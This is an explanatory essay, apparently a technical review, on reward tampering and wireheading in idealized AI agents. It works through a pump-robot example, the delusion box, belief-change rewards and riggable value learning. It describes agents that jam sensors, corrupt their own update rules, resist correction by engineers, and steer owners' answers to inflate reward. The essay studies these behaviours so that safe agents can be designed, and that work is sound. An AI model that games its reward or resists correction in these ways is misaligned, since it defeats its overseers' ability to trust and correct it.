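They identify this with Dewey's proposal. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function makes tampering pointless by rewarding the agent only as long as it follows that policy. In one of their grids, the agent would be rewarded only if it took one step up, moved right, and then stopped.

They concede that this is impractical, because anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy directly. A useful function has to identify a finished task however the agent completed it, which is difficult if the agent can influence how its observations relate to the task. A history-based function also doesn't prevent its own replacement, because the old function cannot penalize anything once a new one is in force. It has to be combined with a method such as current-reward-function optimization.

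### Scoring observations is not scoring the world

Dewey's utility function takes a history of actions and observations as its input, and an observation can be misleading. Suppose the robot's designer sets U(h) to 1 if the last gauge reading is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". Repairing the pump then has an expected utility of 0.74, and jamming the needle at "good" has one of 1, so the robot jams the needle. Dewey's reply to Welch doesn't help, because the present utility function assigns a higher utility to that future. Likewise, the proof about realistic agents shows that the chess program will not replace its utility function, but not that it will refrain from hacking the chessboard program to report wins.

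The utility function also takes the agent's actions as input, so a designer could give a low score to any history in which the robot touches the gauge. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, which discusses an idealized agent called AIXI, objects that such instructions would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any gap in them. It proposes making utility depend on the program that the world runs on and the agent's actions, because together these determine everything that happens. Hibbard (2014) likewise defines utility in terms of the agent's model of its environment.

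The pump robot already works this way. It scores a history by the probability that the pump works, and a history in which the gauge is jammed scores only 0.20, whatever the gauge reads. The score is only as good as the robot's model, which must contain something that corresponds to a working pump and must be right about how a jammed gauge behaves.

### Can a learned value function take the place of the utility function?

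Dewey's agent has to apply its utility function to futures that haven't happened. This is easy if the function scores chess positions but hard if it measures a person's approval, since nobody can ask the person about every future the agent imagines. A reinforcement learning agent might instead learn a value function from past rewards and use it to compare plans. Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, disagreed at first about whether such an agent still counts as an observation-utility agent.

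Demski wanted the agent to have direct access to the reward calculation, and thought that making it learn the reward function was likely to cause trouble. An agent that learns to predict a reward signal may end up pursuing the signal itself. Demski granted that writing the reward function by hand was likely to cause trouble too.

Byrnes replied that in a complicated world, the agent cannot calculate its future rewards directly. It would have to predict such things as whether a person will be pleased. But in the design Byrnes had in mind, the agent picks actions by applying its current value function to imagined futures, so the value function serves as a utility function, though a messier one. The reward is like an outsider who occasionally edits that utility function. When the agent does something bad, the edit makes whatever motivated the action less attractive in future.

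On this account, the agent has no automatic incentive to wirehead. It might still want to if its value function came to rate wireheading highly. Byrnes compared this with people, only some of whom are hedonists. The agent might also have a reason to interfere with the process that edits it, just as a realistic agent resists correction.

Demski found this reasonable but was not reassured. It is hard to find training evidence that would rule out the wrong lesson. If a robot is rewarded each time it repairs a pump, the rewards fit "repair pumps" and "make the reward wire carry 1" equally well, and the two goals lead to different behavior only when the robot gets a chance to short the wire. Demski suspected that designers would need forms of feedback other than reward.

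Demski also suggested that a learned value function must almost never be catastrophically wrong, and that good predictions on average would not be enough. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* gives a reason for this. A planner searches for whatever its learned reward model rates most highly, so it tends to find unfamiliar situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. The more plans the agent can consider, the more of these errors it will find. Byrnes suggested having the agent do nothing when every action has a negative expected value, which would help only if the value function reliably gave catastrophic actions a negative value.

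## Can the agent gain by corrupting its own beliefs?

A planner that searches for errors in a learned value function can also find errors in how its program forms beliefs. Under a belief-change reward, such an error can give the agent as much reward as fixing one would. The agent could cause an error by feeding false observations to its update rule, or by changing the rule so that it misinterprets true ones.

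### The delusion box

The delusion box that Ring and Orseau describe sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the environment produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. Each action includes both something the agent does in the environment and a program that sets d. At first, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that shows the maximum reward or a finished task, whatever the true state.

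Ring and Orseau consider four idealized agents and argue that three of them would use the box. The reinforcement learning agent uses the box to fake its reward but can leave the rest of the observation unchanged and keep learning about the world.

The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. It uses the box if faking the evidence is faster than doing the work. If the work takes seven steps and a convincing fake takes two, the agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists passes 2^(2 − 7), or about 3%, and possibly sooner. The prediction-seeking agent receives utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real environment sometimes surprises it, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict. Both agents have to replace what they see, so they can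 no longer observe the world outside the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world from output that it programmed. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent, if it follows its best policy, does not consistently use the box.

They offer these results as arguments, not full proofs, but the common cause is clear. The agents that use the box calculate utility directly from their observations, which the box controls, so accurate beliefs would not stop them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar point about a reward-maximizing agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. If rewiring the reward yields more than any genuine reward could, rewiring is the best action whatever the agent believes. By contrast, observations affect a belief-change reward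 only through the update rule, so what the agent can gain from the box depends on how that rule treats the box's output.

### Calculating utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied to Ring and Orseau that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the environment. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then considers every sequence of hidden states z that q might have gone through, and averages the utility over them:

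u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

For the pump robot, the hidden state is the condition of the pump, and u(h) is again the probability that the pump works. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can account for having switched on a delusion box. Hibbard points out that without this record, the agent could not account for its own blindness when comparing plans.

Hibbard tests the idea on two toy worlds. In one, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

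In the other world, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two that it does. Chance disrupts the pattern on 1% of steps, so old observations gradually become useless and the agent has to keep looking. Hibbard concedes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further need to look. It would lose this reason to avoid the box but would still gain nothing by using it.

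These are only two examples, and Everitt and colleagues remark in their 2021 paper on reward tampering that Hibbard shows how the method works only in specific cases. The method also requires the designer to refer to something in a model that the agent has not learned yet. Hibbard's example is a utility that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. A program has to match that description to some part of the learned model, and it might find no match or several.

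In a later note, Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but adds that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. This is a fair reply for accidental errors, which an agent has no reason to seek out. But with a belief-change reward, some errors increase the agent's reward, and an otherwise accurate model may contain one of them.

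### A gauge stuck at "good"

Suppose the pump robot has not repaired the pump, and its estimate starts at 0.2. It jams its gauge so that the gauge always reads "good", then looks at it twice. Its reward depends on whether its update rule accounts for the jam.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out the exact form of a Bayesian update for an agent whose actions change the world. The agent first works out what its action has done to the hidden state, then takes the new observation into account:

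predicted(z) = Σ_z′ T(z | z′, a) × old(z′)

new(z) ∝ P(x | z) × predicted(z)

Here a is the agent's last action, x is the observation, and T gives the probability that the action turns state z′ into state z. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. For this to work, the hidden state must describe the gauge as well as the pump.

| Hidden state | At the start | After jamming the gauge | After a "good" reading |
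|---|---|---|---|
| Pump works, gauge free | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump works, gauge jammed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pump broken, gauge free | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump broken, gauge jammed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A jammed gauge reads "good" with probability 1 whether or not the pump works, so the robot's estimate stays at 0.2 and its reward is 0, however often it looks. If the robot had time for a second repair, it would lose by jamming the gauge after the first, because it would give up the 0.135 that a reading from a working gauge was worth. The agents in Hibbard's examples avoid the delusion box for the same reason.

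Now suppose the update rule does not include the possibility of a jammed gauge. A "good" reading is nine times as probable from a working pump as from a broken one, so each look multiplies the odds by 9. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25:

- After one look, the odds are 2.25 and the estimate is 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.692.
- After two looks, the odds are 20.25 and the estimate is 20.25 / 21.25 = 0.953.

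The robot receives a total reward of 0.753, while an honest repair would give it 0.6 on average. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* counts tampering with the observation channel as wireheading. By that definition the robot is wireheading, even though it never changes the program that calculates its reward.

The robot could do slightly better by combining the two plans. With three steps, it can repair the pump, jam the gauge and look once, which brings the estimate to 0.973 and the reward to 0.773. The reward is still higher with a repair, but by only 0.02. With five steps, the repair adds less than 0.001, so even a tiny charge for spare parts would make the robot skip it.

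### Would the robot find this plan?

A robot that used the same faulty model to choose its actions would see no advantage in jamming the gauge. It would expect a good reading with probability 0.26, as if the gauge were not jammed. Its expected reward for looking would be 0, because the law of iterated expectations holds within any consistent model, even a wrong one.

The danger comes when the part of the program that chooses actions has learned something that the update rule leaves out. Ordinary reinforcement learning can easily cause this. If the robot accidentally jams the gauge during training and receives a reward of 0.753, the learning algorithm makes jamming more likely, but the update rule stays as the designer wrote it. The policy can learn to jam the gauge without representing why jamming works.

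The robot can then gain little more reward but can lose a lot. If an inspector opens the pump and shows that it is broken, the estimate falls from 0.953 to 0, and the reward is −0.953. Ring and Orseau found a similar change of priorities in their reinforcement learning agent once the environment could alter its code. In a simplified case, an agent that could always give itself full reward through the box acted just like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its code.

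An update rule can give some protection without treating the jam as certain. Suppose the rule assigns only a 1% probability to the gauge being stuck after the robot jams it. Three good readings then raise the estimate to 0.943, compared with 0.995 under a rule that ignores the possibility. But a gauge that isn't stuck reads "bad" one time in ten even when the pump works, so a long run of good readings is evidence that the gauge is stuck. After 50 of them, the estimate has fallen to 0.274. This protection is slow, so a robot that stopped looking after the third reading would keep nearly all its gain.

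### How to read a causal influence diagram

The pump calculation works because every probability is known. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding possible incentives when the numbers are unknown. It uses causal influence diagrams, which consist of points, called nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond is something the agent tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

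The solid arrows stand for causes, not just correlations. Levine illustrates the difference with fire and smoke. Smoke is a sign of fire, but making smoke with a machine does not start a fire, so the arrow runs from fire to smoke.

An agent can have a reason to control something as a means to utility only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a diamond. One example in *Agent Incentives* is a program that recommends posts and tries to maximize clicks. Posts can change users' opinions, and opinions affect what people click on:

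posts → opinions → clicks

The program might therefore benefit from changing users' opinions. If emotional users are easier to predict, for example, it might promote posts that provoke strong emotions. The suggested remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward.

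For the pump robot with a belief-change reward, two chains lead from action to reward:

action → pump → reading → belief → reward

action → gauge → reading → belief → reward

The designer wants the robot to earn its reward through the pump, but the robot may also be able to earn it through the gauge. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the robot whose update rule allows for the jam has both chains but gains nothing by jamming the gauge. A missing chain rules the incentive out, however capable the agent is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives and that the designer must already know what affects what.

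If the robot's utility depended on the pump alone, the gauge reading could affect utility only by changing what the robot did next. The 2021 paper on reward tampering notes that in such cases, the only reason to influence an observation is to make it more informative. The robot might clean the glass on the gauge, but it would have no reason to jam it. A belief-change reward adds a path to the diagram from the reading to the reward that does not pass through any further action, so the robot could have a reason to jam the gauge.

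### Rocks, diamonds and false pictures

The same paper tests rewarding beliefs in a version of its rocks-and-diamonds grid where the agent can see only four squares to its upper right. The agent's reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area.

Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens, where it stays as the agent moves. Another square adds a fake rock. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, they all come off. An agent that maximizes the reward from its observations covers its view with four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

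The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's belief state:

R_t = R(B_t)

The reward depends on the agent's belief state B_t, a summary of its history that its predictive model uses to forecast observations. B_t might be a table of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network.

The pictures don't necessarily fool this agent. It starts with a clear view, and it can clear the view again later by trying to add a fifth picture. To predict what it will see then, it has to keep track of the real diamonds. A reward function that uses this part of the agent's belief state can reward it for moving real diamonds and ignore the fake ones.

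### What if the predictive model changes?

Further training, or tampering by the agent, could change the predictive model, which contains the agent's update rule. Even if the new model were just as accurate, the reward function could misinterpret its output. For example, the old model might store a 90% probability that the pump works as (0.9, 0.1), and the new one might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that always reads the first number would then start rewarding the robot for broken pumps.

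Everitt and colleagues compare two ways for an agent to plan when its model might change. Both use the present model to score the future, just as current-reward-function optimization uses the present reward settings. Only one takes into account that a new model would change the agent's later actions.

If it does, the diagram contains this chain:

action now → later model → later action → later belief → reward

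The later belief here is the one the present model would assign. According to Claim 8 of the paper, such an agent may have a reason to preserve its predictive model. A pump robot of this kind would not rewrite its update rule to make itself more confident, because it would predict that doing so would lead it to leave broken pumps unrepaired.

But the robot might also resist an engineer who wanted to improve the rule. Hibbard's paper suggests why it might not recognize the improvement. An agent that looks ahead with its present model cannot judge another model to be more accurate, because it assumes that its own predictions are right. To tell which model is better, it has to compare how well each one explains its past observations.

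The other kind of agent plans as if it will always use its present model. A change to the model then has no effect on any action or belief in the plan, so the chain is broken. Claim 9 is that this agent has no reason to influence its predictive model, so it will not corrupt the model to gain reward, and it will not stop an engineer from retraining it. The claim holds only if the agent also assumes that later versions of the model will not give it information about the world.

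The claims concern rewards that depend on one belief state, whereas a belief-change reward compares two. The same reasoning applies if the robot's plans use its present model to calculate both estimates. It fails if the program gives reward for whatever the later model reports, because a shorter chain then appears:

action now → later model → later belief → reward

Suppose the robot can install an update rule that sets the estimate to 1 after any reading. It would then receive 0.8 without touching the pump, just as it would for storing a false inspection record. A designer has to build the protection of Claim 9 into how the agent plans, because calculating the reward from beliefs is not enough.

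### Conditions on the two claims

Both claims assume that the reward function stays the same and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the pump's owner can read the robot's estimate and sends a mechanic whenever it falls below 0.5. The estimate now affects the pump through the mechanic, so the robot might have a reason to change the model that produces the estimate.

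An agent with no reason to tamper with its model may still fail to do its task. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may seek out those states. Everitt and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that an agent that leaves its model alone also preserves the relationship between its beliefs and the world, so designers could, in principle, learn to interpret those beliefs.

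That is easy for the pump robot, which stores a single probability in a known place. In a neural network, someone first has to find the part that represents the pump, if there is one. Hibbard's program for finding John Smith in a learned model faces the same difficulty. Levine describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the internal variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. Levine calls this a first answer, but it does not guarantee that every model can be translated into human terms.

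Another condition is that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. A belief state summarizes the agent's history, so it cannot contain information that the history lacks. Training a model only to predict observations also does not encourage it to track facts that will never affect those observations. If the gauge were permanently jammed and nobody could open the pump, a model could predict every reading without representing the pump.

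A reward function can encourage an agent to look for evidence by rewarding it only when it is confident that it has finished the task. The belief-change reward doesn't encourage this, because an honest look at the gauge earns 0 on average. A robot that has made its last repair therefore has no reason to check whether the repair worked.

### Which self-modifying agent is safe?

Everitt and colleagues divide agents in a similar way in their 2016 paper on self-modification. Besides the hedonistic and realistic agents described earlier, they include an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but overlooks how modifying itself would affect its behavior. Only the realistic agent is safe, although it resists correction. An ignorant agent might damage itself, and in the worst case a hedonistic one would care only about its own survival.

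The safety theorem for realistic agents covers only the situations they reach. They might adopt a policy that would make them act badly in situations they never reach.

A realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. It might then never discover that its model of the world is wrong. A safe attitude towards its utility function therefore does not guarantee accurate beliefs.

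The theorem assumes that self-modification does not change the agent's beliefs, so it does not cover changes to the update rule. The three ways of scoring the future can still extend to such changes by analogy. A hedonistic pump robot would install the rule that always reports 1. An ignorant one would be indifferent to the rule, and a realistic one would reject it because the robot would then neglect repairs.

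The realistic agent corresponds to the one in Claim 8, and the ignorant agent to the one in Claim 9. The 2016 paper treats ignorance as a danger, while the 2021 paper treats it as useful when people need to correct the agent. Both views are right, because an agent with no reason to influence its update rule also has no reason to protect it from damage.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The safety of the realistic agent also depends on its always choosing the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. If an agent may choose actions whose value is up to ε below the best, and γ is its discount factor, the most it can lose after t steps of self-modification is:

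the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the greatest value the agent could achieve is 10. It could lose 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23, and everything by step 67. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts future losses. A change that will reduce value by 0.1 22 steps from now counts as a loss of only about 0.01 today, so it falls within the permitted error.

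Inaccurate beliefs alone do not have this effect. If the agent always chooses the best action according to its beliefs, and those beliefs are off by at most 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65 out of 10. That is a larger initial loss, but it does not grow, and the same limit would apply if the agent could not modify itself. Such an agent has no reason to make changes that look harmful given its almost correct beliefs.

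These are worst-case results for agents with unlimited power to modify themselves and no human correction, so most agents might do much better. The more reassuring result also assumes that the error in the agent's beliefs stays small, but a belief-change reward could give the agent a reason to increase that error.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, doubts that proofs will be enough for practical systems. Such systems are likely to depend on statistical learning, so the best available assurance may be an estimate of the probability of failure. Hibbard makes this point about an agent that learns to predict its own future values and might try to change what people value.

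### Update rules that nothing can correct

Statistical guarantees may not hold if the agent can change how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that learning theory usually assumes a fixed learning procedure, including a fixed range of models the learner can choose from. A learner that can change this range may make it too large for its evidence. Its success on past data would then give no general guarantee about new data.

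Suppose the pump robot can add a new excuse to its update rule after each bad reading. It might blame a damp gauge on Monday and dust on the glass on Tuesday. With enough excuses, the rule can fit any readings and still imply that the pump works. Each excuse keeps the robot's expected utility estimate from falling, so the robot gets more belief-change reward by adding it.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change how it updates its beliefs may keep up its short-term performance while weakening the effect of later correction. Testing the robot's behavior might not expose this, because as long as the gauge reads "good", a robot that has learned to dismiss every bad reading acts just like one with a sound update rule.

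## What if the agent is still learning what its utility function is?

So far, the pump robot has known what its owner wants. A value learner starts without this knowledge. It holds several candidate utility functions, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its expected utility estimate is an average over the candidates as well as over outcomes:

E_t[U] = Σ_w Σ_u P_t(w, u) × u(w)

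Here w runs over the possible outcomes and u over the candidate utility functions.

Suppose the robot has swept the pump house but has not touched the pump, which works with probability 0.2. The owner wants either a working pump or a clean floor, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected utility estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. If it repairs the pump, the estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so the belief-change reward is 0.3. If it instead talks the owner into saying that only the floor mattered, the estimate rises to 1 and the reward is 0.4, although the pump is no more likely to work.

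An honest question would earn the robot nothing on average, because the estimate would be equally likely to rise to 1 or fall to 0.2. The robot gains only by steering the answer. A sound update rule would discount a steered answer, just as it would discount a jammed gauge. But nobody can inspect the owner, as they could a pump, to see which utility function is correct, so the designer has to decide what the owner's words are evidence of. *Learning and manipulating learning* traces part of the problem to this decision, and warns that an agent can manipulate even a learning process that updates a prior on evidence.

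*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum. It earns reward for admitting people who have the right to enter, and it checks that right by asking for a password. The bot therefore has a reason to tell visitors the password and then ask them for it.

### One set of beliefs about events, another about value

Everitt and Hutter study this problem in a design they call value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about its utility function. A judge looks at the state s and issues a reward equal to its true utility. The agent sees only the reward r that its sensor shows, which may differ if the agent has altered the sensor. The agent has two belief distributions:

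- B describes what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor then shows r.
- C describes what is good. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates for which u(s) = r.

B takes altered sensors into account, while C treats every reward as if it came straight from the judge. When the agent sees r in state s, it applies Bayes' rule, which eliminates every candidate that gives s a different utility and yields the updated probabilities C(u | s, r). The value of an action is then:

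V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u

This looks like an agent that cares about utility. Everitt and Hutter proved, however, that if it may choose any action, it behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Every candidate that survives the update assigns utility r to the state, so their average is also r:

Σ_u C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

Substituting r into the formula gives V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, which is the expected reward and no longer contains the utility functions.

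### Losing at chess on purpose

Their chess example shows how this happens. The program can steer the game to a neutral or lost position, and it can set its sensor in any way. The program has two candidate utility functions.

| | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (losing is bad) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ (losing is good) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The true function is u₁, and the program already assigns it probability 2/3. If the program plays honestly for the neutral position, both candidate functions give 0, so the value is 0. If it loses with an honest sensor, the value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

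Now suppose it loses and also fixes the sensor to show 1. Only u₂ predicts a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the update gives:

C(u₂ | lost, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The value of this plan is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, so the program prefers to lose and deceive itself. The deception works only if the program loses, because neither candidate utility function predicts a reward of 1 in the neutral position, and a faked 1 there would rule out both. A belief-change reward would favor the same plan, since the program's estimate would end at 1 instead of 0.

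### Consistency-preserving actions

The remedy exploits the disagreement between B and C. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, in every state s that it might lead to, and for every reward r:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent must assign each reward the same probability that the reward would have if it came from the true utility function. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3.

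The proof that this removes the incentive takes a few lines. For any candidate u, the average probability after the update is:

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
= Σ_r C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
= C(u) × Σ_r C(r | s, u)
= C(u)

The first step replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s), which the test allows, and writes out Bayes' rule. C(r | s) then cancels, and the probabilities of all possible rewards add up to 1. Putting C(u) back into the value formula gives:

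V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. In the chess example, losing is now worth −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the program plays for the neutral position.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. The same law of iterated expectations applies to beliefs about value. If a designer skipped the test and had the agent always score states with its present C(u), the agent would avoid learning, just as the realistic agent resists correction.

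The simulation had 20 states, each combining one of five situations with a sensor that was accurate, reversed the reward's sign, or was stuck at −3 or 3. The reward maximizer always faked the top reward. The value learner had ten candidate utility functions and could take only consistency-preserving actions. Under most settings, all of these actions left the sensor accurate.

The designers did not have to tell the learner which states involved tampering. They needed only a few states in which the sensor was certainly accurate, since B and C must agree there. Each such state gives up to seven equations, one for each possible reward, and two well-chosen states were enough to determine the ten prior probabilities. This is an advantage over listing forbidden acts, though a robot in practical use would have far more than ten candidate utility functions.

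Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward. They do not know how well the theorem holds if B and C match only approximately, or how to construct matching distributions for realistic tasks. The agent might also damage its sensor by accident, or someone else might tamper with it.

Another weakness is that the list of candidate utility functions might include "whatever the sensor shows is good". This candidate fits every reward, real or faked, so no evidence can rule it out. An agent that initially gives it a high probability has a direct reason to alter its sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little probability to matter, but they have not shown this.

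### Conservation of expected ethics

The consistency test is a version of a rule from *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). Armstrong imagines an agent that is 50–50 between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which value is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake if it learns that cake is right, or cause three deaths if it learns that death is right. Judged by what it will believe after asking, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

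An agent could mistakenly judge its later actions by its present, undecided values. One cake then counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5. Asking is worth only 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent stays ignorant. Correcting this mistake does not help if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5, so the agent again doesn't ask.

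Armstrong's rule, conservation of expected ethics, forbids this predictable shift:

average of P(u is correct) after action a = P(u is correct) now

An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must already believe that cake is the right choice, but this is not quite enough to keep it from wanting to avoid information. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It then makes three of the easy one and expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right choice is the hard one, it expects only 1, so it would rather not hear this, even though the probability of cake is 0.5 with or without the news.

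The remedy is to require the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". Everitt and Hutter's test is a partial version of this requirement, because it has to hold in each state separately. Armstrong says he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full requirement, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, points out a more serious gap. Suppose an agent learns from people's answers and expects "yes" and "no" equally often. It could build a robot that rewires people's brains to answer at random, or one that predicts each answer and rewires the person to give the opposite. Both plans keep the average belief at 0.5, so they satisfy the basic rule. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing any such design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from a magic button that rewrote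 human brains.

Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the program subtracts the utility the agent now expects under v and adds the utility it would have expected if it had kept u. For the pump robot, a switch to caring only about the floor would give 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the jump of 0.4 disappears. The drawback is that such an agent has no incentive to learn, and it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now.

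### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, separate two properties that the rewiring example runs together. Their reward functions score whole histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift the average utility function that the agent expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out facts about its environment that its actions cannot change:

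P(u | h) = Σ_μ P(u | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the agent's history and μ ranges over the environments it might be in. The environment determines the probability of each utility function, and the history only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is easier and is worth 10, while being a doctor is worth 1. What the child believes about its parents determines which property holds:

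- If the parents certainly agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career, so the environment alone does not.
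- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its own utility function by picking a parent.

A comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* explains the difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes with an analogy from medical statistics. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects each patient. Similarly, an unriggable process rules out an average effect, while an uninfluenceable process rules out an effect in each case.

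Protection that holds only on average can fail completely. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its utility function rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the program can reverse which utility function it will get, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. "White should win" has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger rule from 2015 would exclude this, because the reversal changes the probability of "white should win" given that the coin lands heads.

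A riggable process can even lead the agent to accept a loss according to every utility function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces utility by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

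They also proved that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average utility functions, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only limited reassurance, because the two processes lead to the same behavior. In the child's case, the replacement treats two parents who agree on "banker" as evidence for 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which is mathematically sound but not what either parent meant.

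Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the story. Money was one step north of the start, a stethoscope was one step south, and the father was nearer than the mother. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent changed its utility function when it heard an answer. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

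| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
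| Both agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids a question because it can predict the answer. Its own score of 4.9 is far above the correct −0.1, so a designer who watched only that score would think the agent was doing well.

### What the owner would have said

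The counterfactual agent scores outcomes with the utility function it would have learned under a harmless default policy chosen by its designer. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize whatever someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the message, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

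In one of their rocks-and-diamonds grids, Everitt and colleagues use a default policy of walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that under this policy the user would have corrected its settings to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. To make such predictions, it must have learned how the user gives corrections, and the user must give them the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

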